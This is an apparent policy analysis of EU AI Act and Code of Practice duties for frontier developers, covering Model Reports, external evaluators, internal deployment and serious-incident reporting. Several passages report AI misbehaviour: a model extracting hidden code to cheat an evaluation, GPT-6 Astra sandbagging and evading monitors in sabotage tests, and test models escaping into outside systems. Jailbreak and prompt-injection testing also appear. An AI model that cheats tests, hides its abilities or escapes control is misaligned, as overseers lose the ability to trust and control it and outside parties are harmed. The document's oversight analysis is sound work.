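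The company must describe the limitations of its safeguards as well as their benefits. One example in the Code is that training a model on instances of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot. The company also explains how its security protections meet its Security Goal and how far they follow outside guidance, such as the RAND research institute's report on protecting model weights.

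The six-month plan covers the techniques and resources the company intends to use to develop the model further, how future versions may differ, and any new safeguards. The developer in the example told the AI Office in March that it had no reinforcement learning planned. If it now plans to use it, it would explain in this plan what it expects the extra training to do.

Measure 7.5 covers developments that could matter beyond a single model, such as a more efficient architecture or a better way to train across many sites. This information could help the AI Office judge whether its other checks still work. For example, if developers could easily split a large training run between dozens of small data centres, officials would learn less from watching the large ones.

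### Two versions of the reasons for proceeding

Measure 7.2 sets out the core of the report. The company must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. It must also give the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

Suppose the developer ran its cyber test ten times on each of the 20 networks. The model succeeded in 12 of the 200 attempts, spread over three networks. That puts it in Tier 1, but within the safety margin for Tier 2. An inadequate paragraph might read:

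> The model scored below our Tier 2 threshold for cyber offence and performs comparably to other models on the market. Extensive internal and external testing found no evidence of unacceptable risk. We have put robust safeguards in place and will continue to monitor the model closely.

An acceptable one might read:

> We tested a version of the model without refusal training and gave it the tools a skilled attacker would use. It broke into 3 of 20 test networks, succeeding in 12 of 200 attempts. Tier 2 starts at 4 networks, but we apply its safeguards from 2 as a safety margin, so only vetted customers may use the model for security work. Outside testers tried 300 times to get the public version to attack the same three networks. They got past its filters 9 times but never completed an attack. We therefore consider the remaining risk acceptable. We would reconsider if any version broke into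 6 networks, if someone published a reliable way past the filters, or if a vetted customer used the model in an attack. Our chief risk officer approved the release on 30 August 2027 after hearing from the outside testers, and no government took part.

Everything in the inadequate paragraph could be true. But "no evidence" means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers looked, and a competitor's similar model may also be dangerous. The paragraph also hides the most important fact about the result, that the developer must restrict the model under its own rules.

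The acceptable paragraph connects the score to a tier, the tier to a safeguard, and the safeguard to a test of whether it works. It also commits the developer to reassess at a stated point. Tier 3 starts at 12 networks, but the safety margin would bring in the Tier 3 safeguards at six. If one of the listed conditions is met, the developer has grounds to update its report and cannot easily claim later that the event was unimportant.

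An official could still disagree with the acceptable paragraph, because the 20 test networks may be easier or harder to attack than a hospital's, and halving the threshold may not leave enough margin. But the developer has at least given its reasons in a form that someone can challenge.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Code leaves companies too much discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life at which developers make value judgements, and have companies explain their choice at each one. The inadequate paragraph would fail even under the current Code, because it leaves out the safety margin, the conditions and the decision. Her criticism applies better to a company that adds a vague sentence on each, because the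 Code requires a "detailed" justification but does not define how much detail is enough.

### Evaluation results and samples

The company must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, it describes the tasks, the scoring and the steps it took to draw out the model's full ability, and compares the scores with human performance where it can. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when the model shows its full ability. If the difference is large, officials can see that safety depends heavily on the safeguards.

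The scoring rules can determine which tier a model falls into. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, assuming that a model that refuses may be unwilling rather than unable. Suppose the developer in the example had tested a version that broke into three networks and refused to attack five others. The model would score 3 and need the Tier 2 safeguards if refusals counted as failures, but would score 8 and need the Tier 3 safeguards if they counted as successes. In the second case, the developer would have to protect the model better against theft before releasing it.

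Cheating causes a similar problem that a score alone would not reveal. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

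For this reason, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But if the developer in the example picks five of its 200 attempts at random, there is a 73 per cent chance that none shows a successful break-in, and an official who read only those samples might think the model could not break in. The Code partly solves this by requiring developers to add any runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk. The developer should therefore include at least one successful attack on each of the three networks. The AI Office can also ask for a larger random sample.

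### When outsiders must test the model

A signatory must have independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip this only if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if it searched early enough and found no adequately qualified evaluators. The Code suggests a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days. A signatory that finds none must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

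Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security. They must also be independent, which the Code's glossary defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control. The glossary does not expressly bar developers from paying evaluators, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting this definition.

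The company must give evaluators adequate access, information and time. Access includes, as appropriate, the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate amount of time for most risks and evaluation methods.

These periods make it important to start early. Training in the main example ends on Friday 4 June 2027. If the developer opens its call for evaluators on 7 June, the call can close on 2 July, and the evaluators can work from 12 July to 6 August. That leaves a month before the planned release on 6 September. If the developer waits until 2 August to open the call, the evaluators cannot finish before 24 September.

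Recent evaluations have been shorter and narrower than this. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, using five tasks and 10 business days of API access. It examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not assess whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds or whether the model had particular alignment properties.

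Ten days may be enough for an evaluator that reuses established tests. But METR's work mainly concerns loss of control, so Anthropic would need other evaluators for biological weapons, cyber offence and manipulation unless an exception applied. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also names Frontier Design as an external evaluator and implies there may have been others.

OpenAI gave METR broader access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including raw chains of thought and a version with fewer restrictions, but the terms on publication were stricter. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's public summary because METR had received sensitive information under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary on Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text.

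Under Measure 7.4, a company includes any available external reports in its Model Report, to the extent that evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. An evaluator that needs the company's approval to publish does not have full control. OpenAI could fairly reply that the measure also respects existing confidentiality obligations, but that reading would let a company weaken the protection by having every evaluator sign a confidentiality agreement. The Code partly addresses this by letting evaluators send the details of their access and resources directly to the AI Office.

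The Code does not give any particular institution a right to test a model. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A signatory could do the same as long as it had other qualified evaluators.

External testing continues after release. Unless a model is similarly safe or safer for the risk in question, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. Its disclosure policy may not allow it to delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

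### When a model needs less

A company can save much work by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". An older model can serve as the reference if the company put it on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or if it has been through a full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report. The company must also know enough about the older model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

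The new model then has to pass a comparison for each risk:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

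A model that meets the criteria for cyber offence does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it meets them for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. The company must still send a Model Report explaining how both models meet the criteria. If the older model later stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

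This route favours established developers because the Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models, while a newcomer relying on another company's model would have to prove it. A competitor's model that is available only through a programming interface would rarely qualify, because the newcomer could not inspect its architecture or safeguards.

Claude Opus 5.5 shows how the test might apply, whether or not Anthropic used it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that its results on chemical and biological risks differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic would have had a plausible case for similar safety there. The case would have been harder to make for cyber offence, because Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card.

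Timing could also have been an obstacle, because Mythos 5.1 could not serve as a reference until the AI Office had its full Model Report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. If the company had released the model in the EU that day and delayed the report by 15 business days, the report would have been due on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched Opus 5.5.

Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", may include less detail in their Model Reports as far as their size and capacity make this necessary. Under the Code's general principle (Samwald and colleagues), detail should be proportionate to the risk. For example, a 30-person company could shorten its account of how it built each test, but it should not leave out an alarming result. The Code does not give small companies later deadlines for the report.

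### Release day and the 15-day delay

The company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time of release, through a public link or a secure channel that the AI Office specifies. The developer in the main example has decided to release its model on Monday 6 September 2027, which also moves its first Framework assessment to 6 September 2028.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 July to 6 August 2027 | Outside evaluators test the model |
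| 30 August | The developer decides that the risks are acceptable |
| 6 September | Release; the full Model Report is due, or an interim one |
| 27 September | Last day for a delayed full report |
| 6 March 2028 | First six-monthly update, if no earlier update has restarted the count |

A company can use the 15-business-day delay only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, and it must send an interim report without delay. This report must give the reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risk landscape, as set out in Measures 7.2 and 7.5.

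Officials could therefore have the developer's conclusion for three weeks without the full evaluation results, samples or description of safeguards. The acceptable paragraph above would at least give them the main score and the tests of the filters, both of which the inadequate one omits.

The three extra weeks are only for submitting the report to the AI Office. The developer must still complete its full risk assessment, including testing, before release. If officials find on 27 September that it ran an important evaluation on 15 September, they will be less likely to believe that it delayed the report in good faith.

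The Code does not explain how a company can find out whether the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The sensible course is to ask well before release and have the full report ready in case the answer is no. A company that assumes it may delay the report could miss the deadline without realising it.

### Keeping the report up to date

If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. It can reuse earlier assessments that still apply. Further training, new tools and more computing power during use can all trigger an update if they materially undermine the case for the model's safety. Better test methods can also trigger one if they cast doubt on the original results.

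The company has five business days after confirming an updated report to provide it to the AI Office, so the change can go live before the Office receives the update. Suppose the developer in the example decides to let its model control a web browser from Monday 10 January 2028, and this undermines its original reasoning. If it confirms the updated report on Friday 7 January, it must provide access by Friday 14 January. Customers could therefore use the new feature for four days before any official sees the report. The 15-day delay is also available for updates, on the same conditions as before.

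At least every six months, companies must also update the reports on their most capable models on the market. They can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report, or if they will release a more capable model within a month.

A company that releases a better model every five months might rarely have to produce a six-monthly update. The AI Office would still get a report on each new model, but it might learn little more about an older model that millions of people still use, unless something undermined the original case for that model's safety.

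As with the Framework, each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog.

### Two system cards from September 2026

Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders have to rely on system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models. A card can show that a company ran a certain test or gave a certain reason, but an omission from the card doesn't show that the company failed to tell the AI Office, because the Model Report may contain much more. Outsiders also can't tell from a card whether the company sent a full report on release day or took the extra 15 days.

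CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism. Even those tests appeared to lack validity. CSET considered the measures in the Code much more rigorous than companies' practices at the time.

The table compares the Code with public statements from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It lists examples of what the companies disclosed and is not a test of compliance.

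| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Description | An upgrade to Opus 5, with gains in coding, scientific reasoning and long professional tasks | Diverse, filtered training data; reinforcement learning to reason before answering |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Not capable enough to assist with novel chemical or biological weapons, in Anthropic's judgement | Stronger safeguards for a model that has reached OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold |
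| 7.3 Assessment and safeguards | Comparisons with earlier models; a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks | Jailbreak tests with confidence intervals; monitoring of all use that involves tools |
| 7.4 External reports | METR's summary | Prompt-injection tests with Gray Swan, a security company |
| 7.5 Wider changes | No sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI | Reasoning that is harder to monitor than its predecessor's |

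Anthropic's argument on biological weapons relies on its earlier decision that certain weaknesses kept Mythos 5.1 below the company's threshold for novel weapons. It found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of those weaknesses. This is a reasonable way to assess a similar model, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the decision on Mythos 5.1. An official would want to read both reports together to see which weaknesses had disappeared.

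On misalignment, Anthropic refers readers to its August *Risk Report* (2026). There it bases its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists ways it might be wrong. One is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The Code lets signatories refer to reports they have already given the AI Office. Because the *Risk Report* came out before Opus 5.5, Anthropic would also have to explain why its reasoning applies to the newer model.

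OpenAI reports that in its internal tests of indirect prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, the model resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, up from 96.23 per cent. Failures fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about 2. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. These improvements alone do not establish that the remaining risk is acceptable, which Measure 7.2 requires a company to show.

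OpenAI's most useful disclosure is that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. But low scores are less reassuring when a model can hide its abilities. In a Model Report, OpenAI would need to explain how it had ruled out deliberate underperformance in its other evaluations, and how much more monitoring it could lose before its reasons for proceeding no longer held.

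OpenAI also keeps a dated change log, with six entries between 9 and 29 September. Most describe specific changes, such as corrected health benchmark results after a configuration error, but the log has no version numbers. The last entry adds an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI describes them as built on existing capabilities, so it could argue that it had not changed the model and did not need to finish an updated report before launch. An official should ask whether dots give Astra any new tools, because the Code counts access to additional tools as a possible reason for an update.

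## Reporting on models in internal use or limited release

Developers often use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some models are never released. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a chapter of a legal commentary, Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. He also cites a METR report that puts companies' best internal models about two months ahead of their public ones.

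Researchers call the internal use of models "internal deployment". Pistillo applies the term whenever a provider makes a model or system available within its own organisation, whether for legal work or for designing its next model. He adapted this definition from Stix and colleagues' *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The AI Act is unclear on whether it covers such use, and Pistillo regards the question as open.

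### The texts on each side

| Text | What it provides | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(63) | Excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market | Release |
| Articles 3(3), 3(9) and 3(10) | A provider develops a model and places it on the market, meaning its first supply for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity | Release |
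| Article 2(8) | Excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market or a system is in service | Release |
| Recital 97, on timing | The duties apply "once" a model is on the market | Release |
| Recital 97, on a provider's own systems | A model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service | Some internal use |
| Recital 97, on internal processes | No duties for purely internal use that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights | Release, with exceptions |
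| Article 52(1) | The provider must notify once it knows that the condition "will be met" | Training |
| Recitals 114 and 115 | Providers reduce risk, and where appropriate protect the model, along its entire lifecycle | Training |
| Commission guidelines | The lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run | Training |
| Code, Measure 4.2 | A signatory may continue development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable | Training, for signatories |

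Pistillo explains that a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. This weakens both the case for covering unreleased models, which relies heavily on recitals, and the exemption for internal processes, which appears only in a recital.

### Release or training?

The best argument that the duties begin at release rests on the word "provider". Chapter V places its duties on providers, and under Article 3(3) a company becomes a model's provider by developing it and placing it on the market. A company that has not released its model is therefore not yet its provider. Article 2(1)(a) supports this reading because it applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. Putting a system into service includes a company's own use, so the legislators chose to cover own use for systems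 but not for models.

The legal commentator Zhang Ying makes much the same argument in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). She considers this a structural gap, because the legislators had a finished model in mind, while the models that got out of control in 2026 were still in testing.

Article 52(1) is a problem for the view that nobody is a provider before release, because it plainly provides for notice before release and, on that view, nobody could owe it. The natural reply is that the article makes a limited exception, under which companies that plan to release a model must notify the Commission early but have no other duties until release.

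The best argument that a developer's duties begin during training is that Article 52(1) calls the developer a provider while its model is still in training. The legislators therefore can't have meant provider status to begin at release anywhere in the chapter. The European Commission also dates the second-tier duties from the moment a model has high-impact capabilities, not from its release. Starting during training also makes practical sense, because a developer that waits until release to consider security cannot recover weights stolen earlier.

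Both arguments are overstated and tend to conflate two questions that Pistillo separates: what a company must do before releasing a model the Act covers, and whether the Act covers a model the company never releases. If a model is going to be released on the EU market, duties that start before release explain both Article 52(1) and the references to the lifecycle. If the model will stay inside the company, no release will follow, so the Commission would have to show that internal use is itself enough to bring the model under the Act.

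### A model in training for the EU market

The developer in the main example has to notify by 15 March 2027 under either view, because it plans to release its model in the EU and knows the model will pass the threshold.

The two views differ on when the second-tier duties begin. Under the first, they apply during training, from 23 April, when the model passes 10^25 FLOP; under the second, they apply from release on 6 September, 136 days later. If thieves copied the weights in June, the first view would mean that the developer already had to protect them adequately and might have to report the theft as a serious incident. Under the second view, the Act would not yet require either.

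The gap is smaller for a developer that has signed the Code, because it has promised to confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and not to continue training if the risks are unacceptable. But the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act, so if the Act's duties had not started, the Commission would struggle to treat a broken promise as a breach of the law.

If the developer decided in July to keep the model for its own staff, it would already have notified the Commission. The guidelines contain no procedure for withdrawing a notification, but the developer should tell the AI Office about the change because it raises a different legal question.

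### A model that only staff use

Suppose the developer builds its model into a coding agent, and its engineers use the agent to write training code for the next model. Nobody outside the company has access.

Pistillo offers two ways the Act might apply. The first is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include supplying a model for use in the provider's own business. He has doubts about this reading because it would erase most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

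He finds the second route more persuasive. The coding agent is an AI system, and under Article 3(11) a company puts a system into service by supplying it "for own use in the Union". Under recital 97, a model inside such a system counts as on the market. If engineers in the developer's Dublin office use the agent, the model would be on the EU market and Chapter V would apply. This could cover a lot of internal use, because a model usually needs tools and permissions to be useful to staff, and adding them turns the model into a system.

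Whether a developer that uses an agent internally puts it into service in the EU depends on where its engineers work. If they are all in San Francisco, the developer does not. Article 2(1)(c) of the AI Act also covers systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it. Pistillo's example is research results that a company shares with its European staff. But that article applies to systems and does not establish that the underlying model is on the market.

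The developer's best defence is recital 97's exemption for purely internal processes, which applies "in any case" and so seems to limit the coding-agent route. Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. The dispute would then be about whether the agent is essential to a product or service for others. The developer could argue that customers buy the current model, and that its engineers could write the code for the next one themselves. An official could answer that the next model is also a product, and that the company could not build it on schedule without the agent. The official's argument gets stronger as the agent does more of the work.

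The coding agent is unlikely to qualify for the exclusion in Article 2(6), which covers models and systems "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products, and writing code for a commercial model seems to be product research.

For borderline models, Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which also treats scientific and product research differently. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can include scaling up a factory process. Applied to AI, the test would exempt a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive in order to study deception in a laboratory, but not work on using chips more efficiently in training. Pistillo admits that size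 is an uncertain guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is used for scientific research despite its enormous size, and EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly without considering its scale.

Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it could apply to a company's modest in-house tool and miss its most capable model. This is a good reason to amend the Act, but weaker evidence of what it means now. He himself notes that this result might be consistent with a law that places lighter duties on model providers than on system providers.

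The Act probably does not cover the coding agent if only staff outside the EU use it. If staff in Dublin use it, the Commission has an arguable case that the Act applies. If it does, the developer would have to submit a notification and meet the rest of the second-tier duties. As a signatory, it would also have to submit a Model Report, presumably by the day the Dublin engineers first got access.

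The AI Office might learn about the agent even if the Act does not cover it. The six-month plan in the Model Report on a released model must mention any other AI models or systems that the company will use to develop that model further.

### A model for selected partners

The definition of "placing on the market" has no minimum number of customers, and it covers supply free of charge. If one European bank gets access to a model for use in its business, the developer has probably placed the model on the EU market, even if it calls the arrangement a "preview" or "research access".

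A developer that supplies only partners outside the EU has a better case for waiting to report. It should still check whether those partners have European staff who will use the model, or will build it into products for sale in Europe.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had far-reaching hacking capabilities and gave it to a small group of mainly American companies so they could fix flaws in their software, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. CPO Magazine, which covers data protection and security, reported that the first group had 40 participants.

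European authorities had to rely on what Anthropic told them. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that in April, Germany's cybersecurity agency was discussing the model with Anthropic but could not test it, while the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested it and published its findings. The Commission did not answer when asked whether the AI Office had access. In May, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it had tried for weeks without success to get access.

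OpenAI, by contrast, was sharing GPT-5.5 Cyber with the AI Office, businesses and governments under an EU Cyber Action Plan that included security briefings, The Parliament Magazine reported. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that around the same time, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to the same article, Regnier responded that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would ensure that it got access to Mythos if needed.

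Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for information about Mythos and access to it. On 2 June, Anthropic confirmed that it would give 150 more organisations in about 15 countries access to the model, including ENISA. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides then had to agree on how ENISA could use it securely.

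A US government directive added to the delay. According to the technology site Techzine, it barred foreign nationals from using the later Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch it off worldwide until the restriction ended on 30 June. Even then, only approved American organisations could use the model. By September, ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported. OpenAI had only just released Astra, whereas access to Mythos had taken months to negotiate. ENISA still did not have the newer Mythos 5.1.

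The April preview may not have counted as a release in the EU if the first partners used it only in the United States. The June expansion probably did count if any of the new organisations was a business in the EU. ENISA's access is harder to classify because lending a model to a public agency for testing is not obviously a commercial activity.

The talks were about access to the model, which is not one of the four disclosures. A Model Report would have given Anthropic's test results and reasons for proceeding to the AI Office, but not the chance to check them. ENISA can now run its own tests, but the AI Office, not ENISA, supervises model providers under the Act. OpenAI did give the AI Office its cyber model.

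### Models that escape from testing

In the summer of 2026, models under test at several companies got into the systems of outside organisations. By mid-October, the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, describes an investigation that raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

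Some lawyers think the AI Act does not require reporting on models in internal use, because it applies only to models already on the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported similar doubts in September about how far the Commission's powers extend. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Benifei's view carries some weight because he helped write the law, though the four were also complaining that the EU had shelved separate rules on liability for AI.

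The Commission disagrees. Regnier said it could enforce the Act against any provider "starting from the testing phase" after a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico was more precise, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing as such, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

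This trigger is hard to find in the Act. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to someone, and a developer that loses control of a model has not supplied it to anyone. The Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market, but that definition identifies which risks a provider must deal with, not when the provider's duties begin.

The Commission's position would also leave it with little to enforce. If the Act starts to apply only when a model escapes, the developer probably could not have breached a duty to prevent the escape, because the careless testing would have happened before the law applied. The Commission might still be able to require an incident report and corrective measures.

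The guidelines provide a better argument, because they treat all of a provider's versions from one large pre-training run as the same model. If one version is already on sale in the EU, testing another does not happen "prior to" the model's release, so the exclusion in Article 2(8) no longer applies. OpenAI said that the models that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased one, which suggests that the others were versions, with fewer safeguards, of models already on sale. The Commission could apply the Act to those versions without claiming that an escape counts as a release, and could examine what OpenAI did before and after the escape.

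This argument would not apply to a model from a new pre-training run that no customer had used. It also relies on the Commission's broad notion of a model, which a court could reject. Punto Informatico suggests that the Commission's interpretation could lead to its first legal disputes with the companies, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the matter.

### What a cautious provider can do

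A developer can limit its exposure without knowing which side is right. The cheapest step is to notify the Commission of any model that will pass 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer is sure that nobody will use the model in the EU. The developer can protect its legal position by adding a sentence to the notice:

> We currently plan to use this model only inside the company, and we file this notice without accepting that Article 52(1) applies to it.

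Filing the notice reveals an internal project and could put the model on the Commission's public list. The developer should therefore mark the project's existence as confidential and explain why. A developer that would rather not file should record its reasons within the two-week filing period, because an explanation written after an incident will be less convincing.

The developer should also treat a model's first internal use as a separate decision. Before staff get access, and certainly before the model can change code or train other models by itself, the developer should assess the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. Signatories have already promised to do this under Measure 4.2.

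The developer should log which staff used each version, in which country and for what, because its legal arguments depend on these facts and they are easy to lose. If it relies on a model being outside the EU, it should block access from its European offices and clearly exclude the EU in its contracts with partners. If it relies on the research exemption, it should keep research models out of product work, because the exemption requires research to be the model's "sole purpose".

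For a limited release, a signatory's safest course is to treat the day the first European partner gets access as the release date, and to count its deadlines for the Framework and the Model Report from that day. Outside testing can take months to arrange, so a company planning a quick preview for a few partners may have to start looking for evaluators before it has chosen the partners.

If a model under test gets into someone else's systems in the EU, the developer should report it as a serious incident, while making the same reservation about whether the Act applies. The Commission has said it will treat such cases as covered, and the developer could defend an unnecessary report more easily than a failure to report.

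## Reporting serious incidents and other signs of risk

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires every provider of a model with systemic risk, signatory or not, to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Providers must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted such duties for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

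### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
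- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 covers providers of models, who don't necessarily make systems. This usually makes little difference, because a model reaches people through a system such as a chatbot or an agent. Recital 115 also refers to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" (full text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*). That supports applying the definition to models, though it is only a recital.

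The mismatch matters more if someone steals a model's weights, because no AI system has malfunctioned and the thief may not have hurt anyone yet. A provider could argue that it has nothing to report until someone uses the stolen model to do harm.

The Code has a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly include the theft of model weights. But it does not define "serious incident", and its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a signatory could try the same argument. That argument would be weak, because signatories also accept that they should interpret the Code in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk.

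Commission guidance does not appear to have settled the question. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers Article 73, the parallel duty for high-risk AI systems, and expressly excludes Article 55(1)(c). The law firm Freshfields reads it the same way in *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). A model provider could use the draft's interpretation of the shared definition, but could not be sure the Commission would accept it.

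The Commission published a template on 4 November 2025 for reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template's fields follow the Code's list of required information. The template helps a provider write a report, but not decide whether one is required. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* still described the law as not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

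### The deadlines

The Act sets no number of days. Measure 9.3 of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, gives signatories four deadlines for an initial report.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days |
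| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment; breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, even indirectly, not when the harm occurred. It is enough for the company to "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. Unlike other deadlines in the Code, these are not set in business days, so weekends presumably count. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

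A provider that has not signed the Code only has to report "without undue delay", but it would probably have trouble defending a report made long after the deadline for signatories.

Suppose a vetted customer of the developer in the main example uses the model to attack a hospital on 20 September 2027, locking its patient records. On 6 October, police show the developer evidence that points to the customer's account. The developer now has good reason to suspect its model was involved, so it must report the breach by 11 October. If the hospital counts as critical infrastructure and has lost the records for good, the two-day deadline applies and the report is due by 8 October. If a patient died because of the attack, the developer has 10 days to report the death, but the deadline for reporting the breach stays the same.

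The developer must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. If it filed the first report on 11 October, the next is due by 8 November. An incident is resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution, so if the developer resolves the incident on 2 December, it must file by 31 January 2028. The developer decides when it has done enough, but it has little to gain by delaying, since it would have to keep sending intermediate reports.

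### What the first report contains

The initial report covers seven items. The developer in the example might fill them in like this:

| Item | Entry on 11 October 2027 |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Attack on 20 September; end date unknown, as the hospital is still restoring records |
| Harm and victims | One hospital lost access to its patient records; effect on patients not yet known |
| Chain of events | The customer passed our vetting on 9 September and used the model to help plan and carry out the attack |
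| Model involved | The version for vetted security customers |
| Evidence of the model's involvement | Session logs from the customer's account, which match the times in the police evidence |
| Company's response | Suspended the account on 6 October; now reviewing the sessions of all vetted customers |
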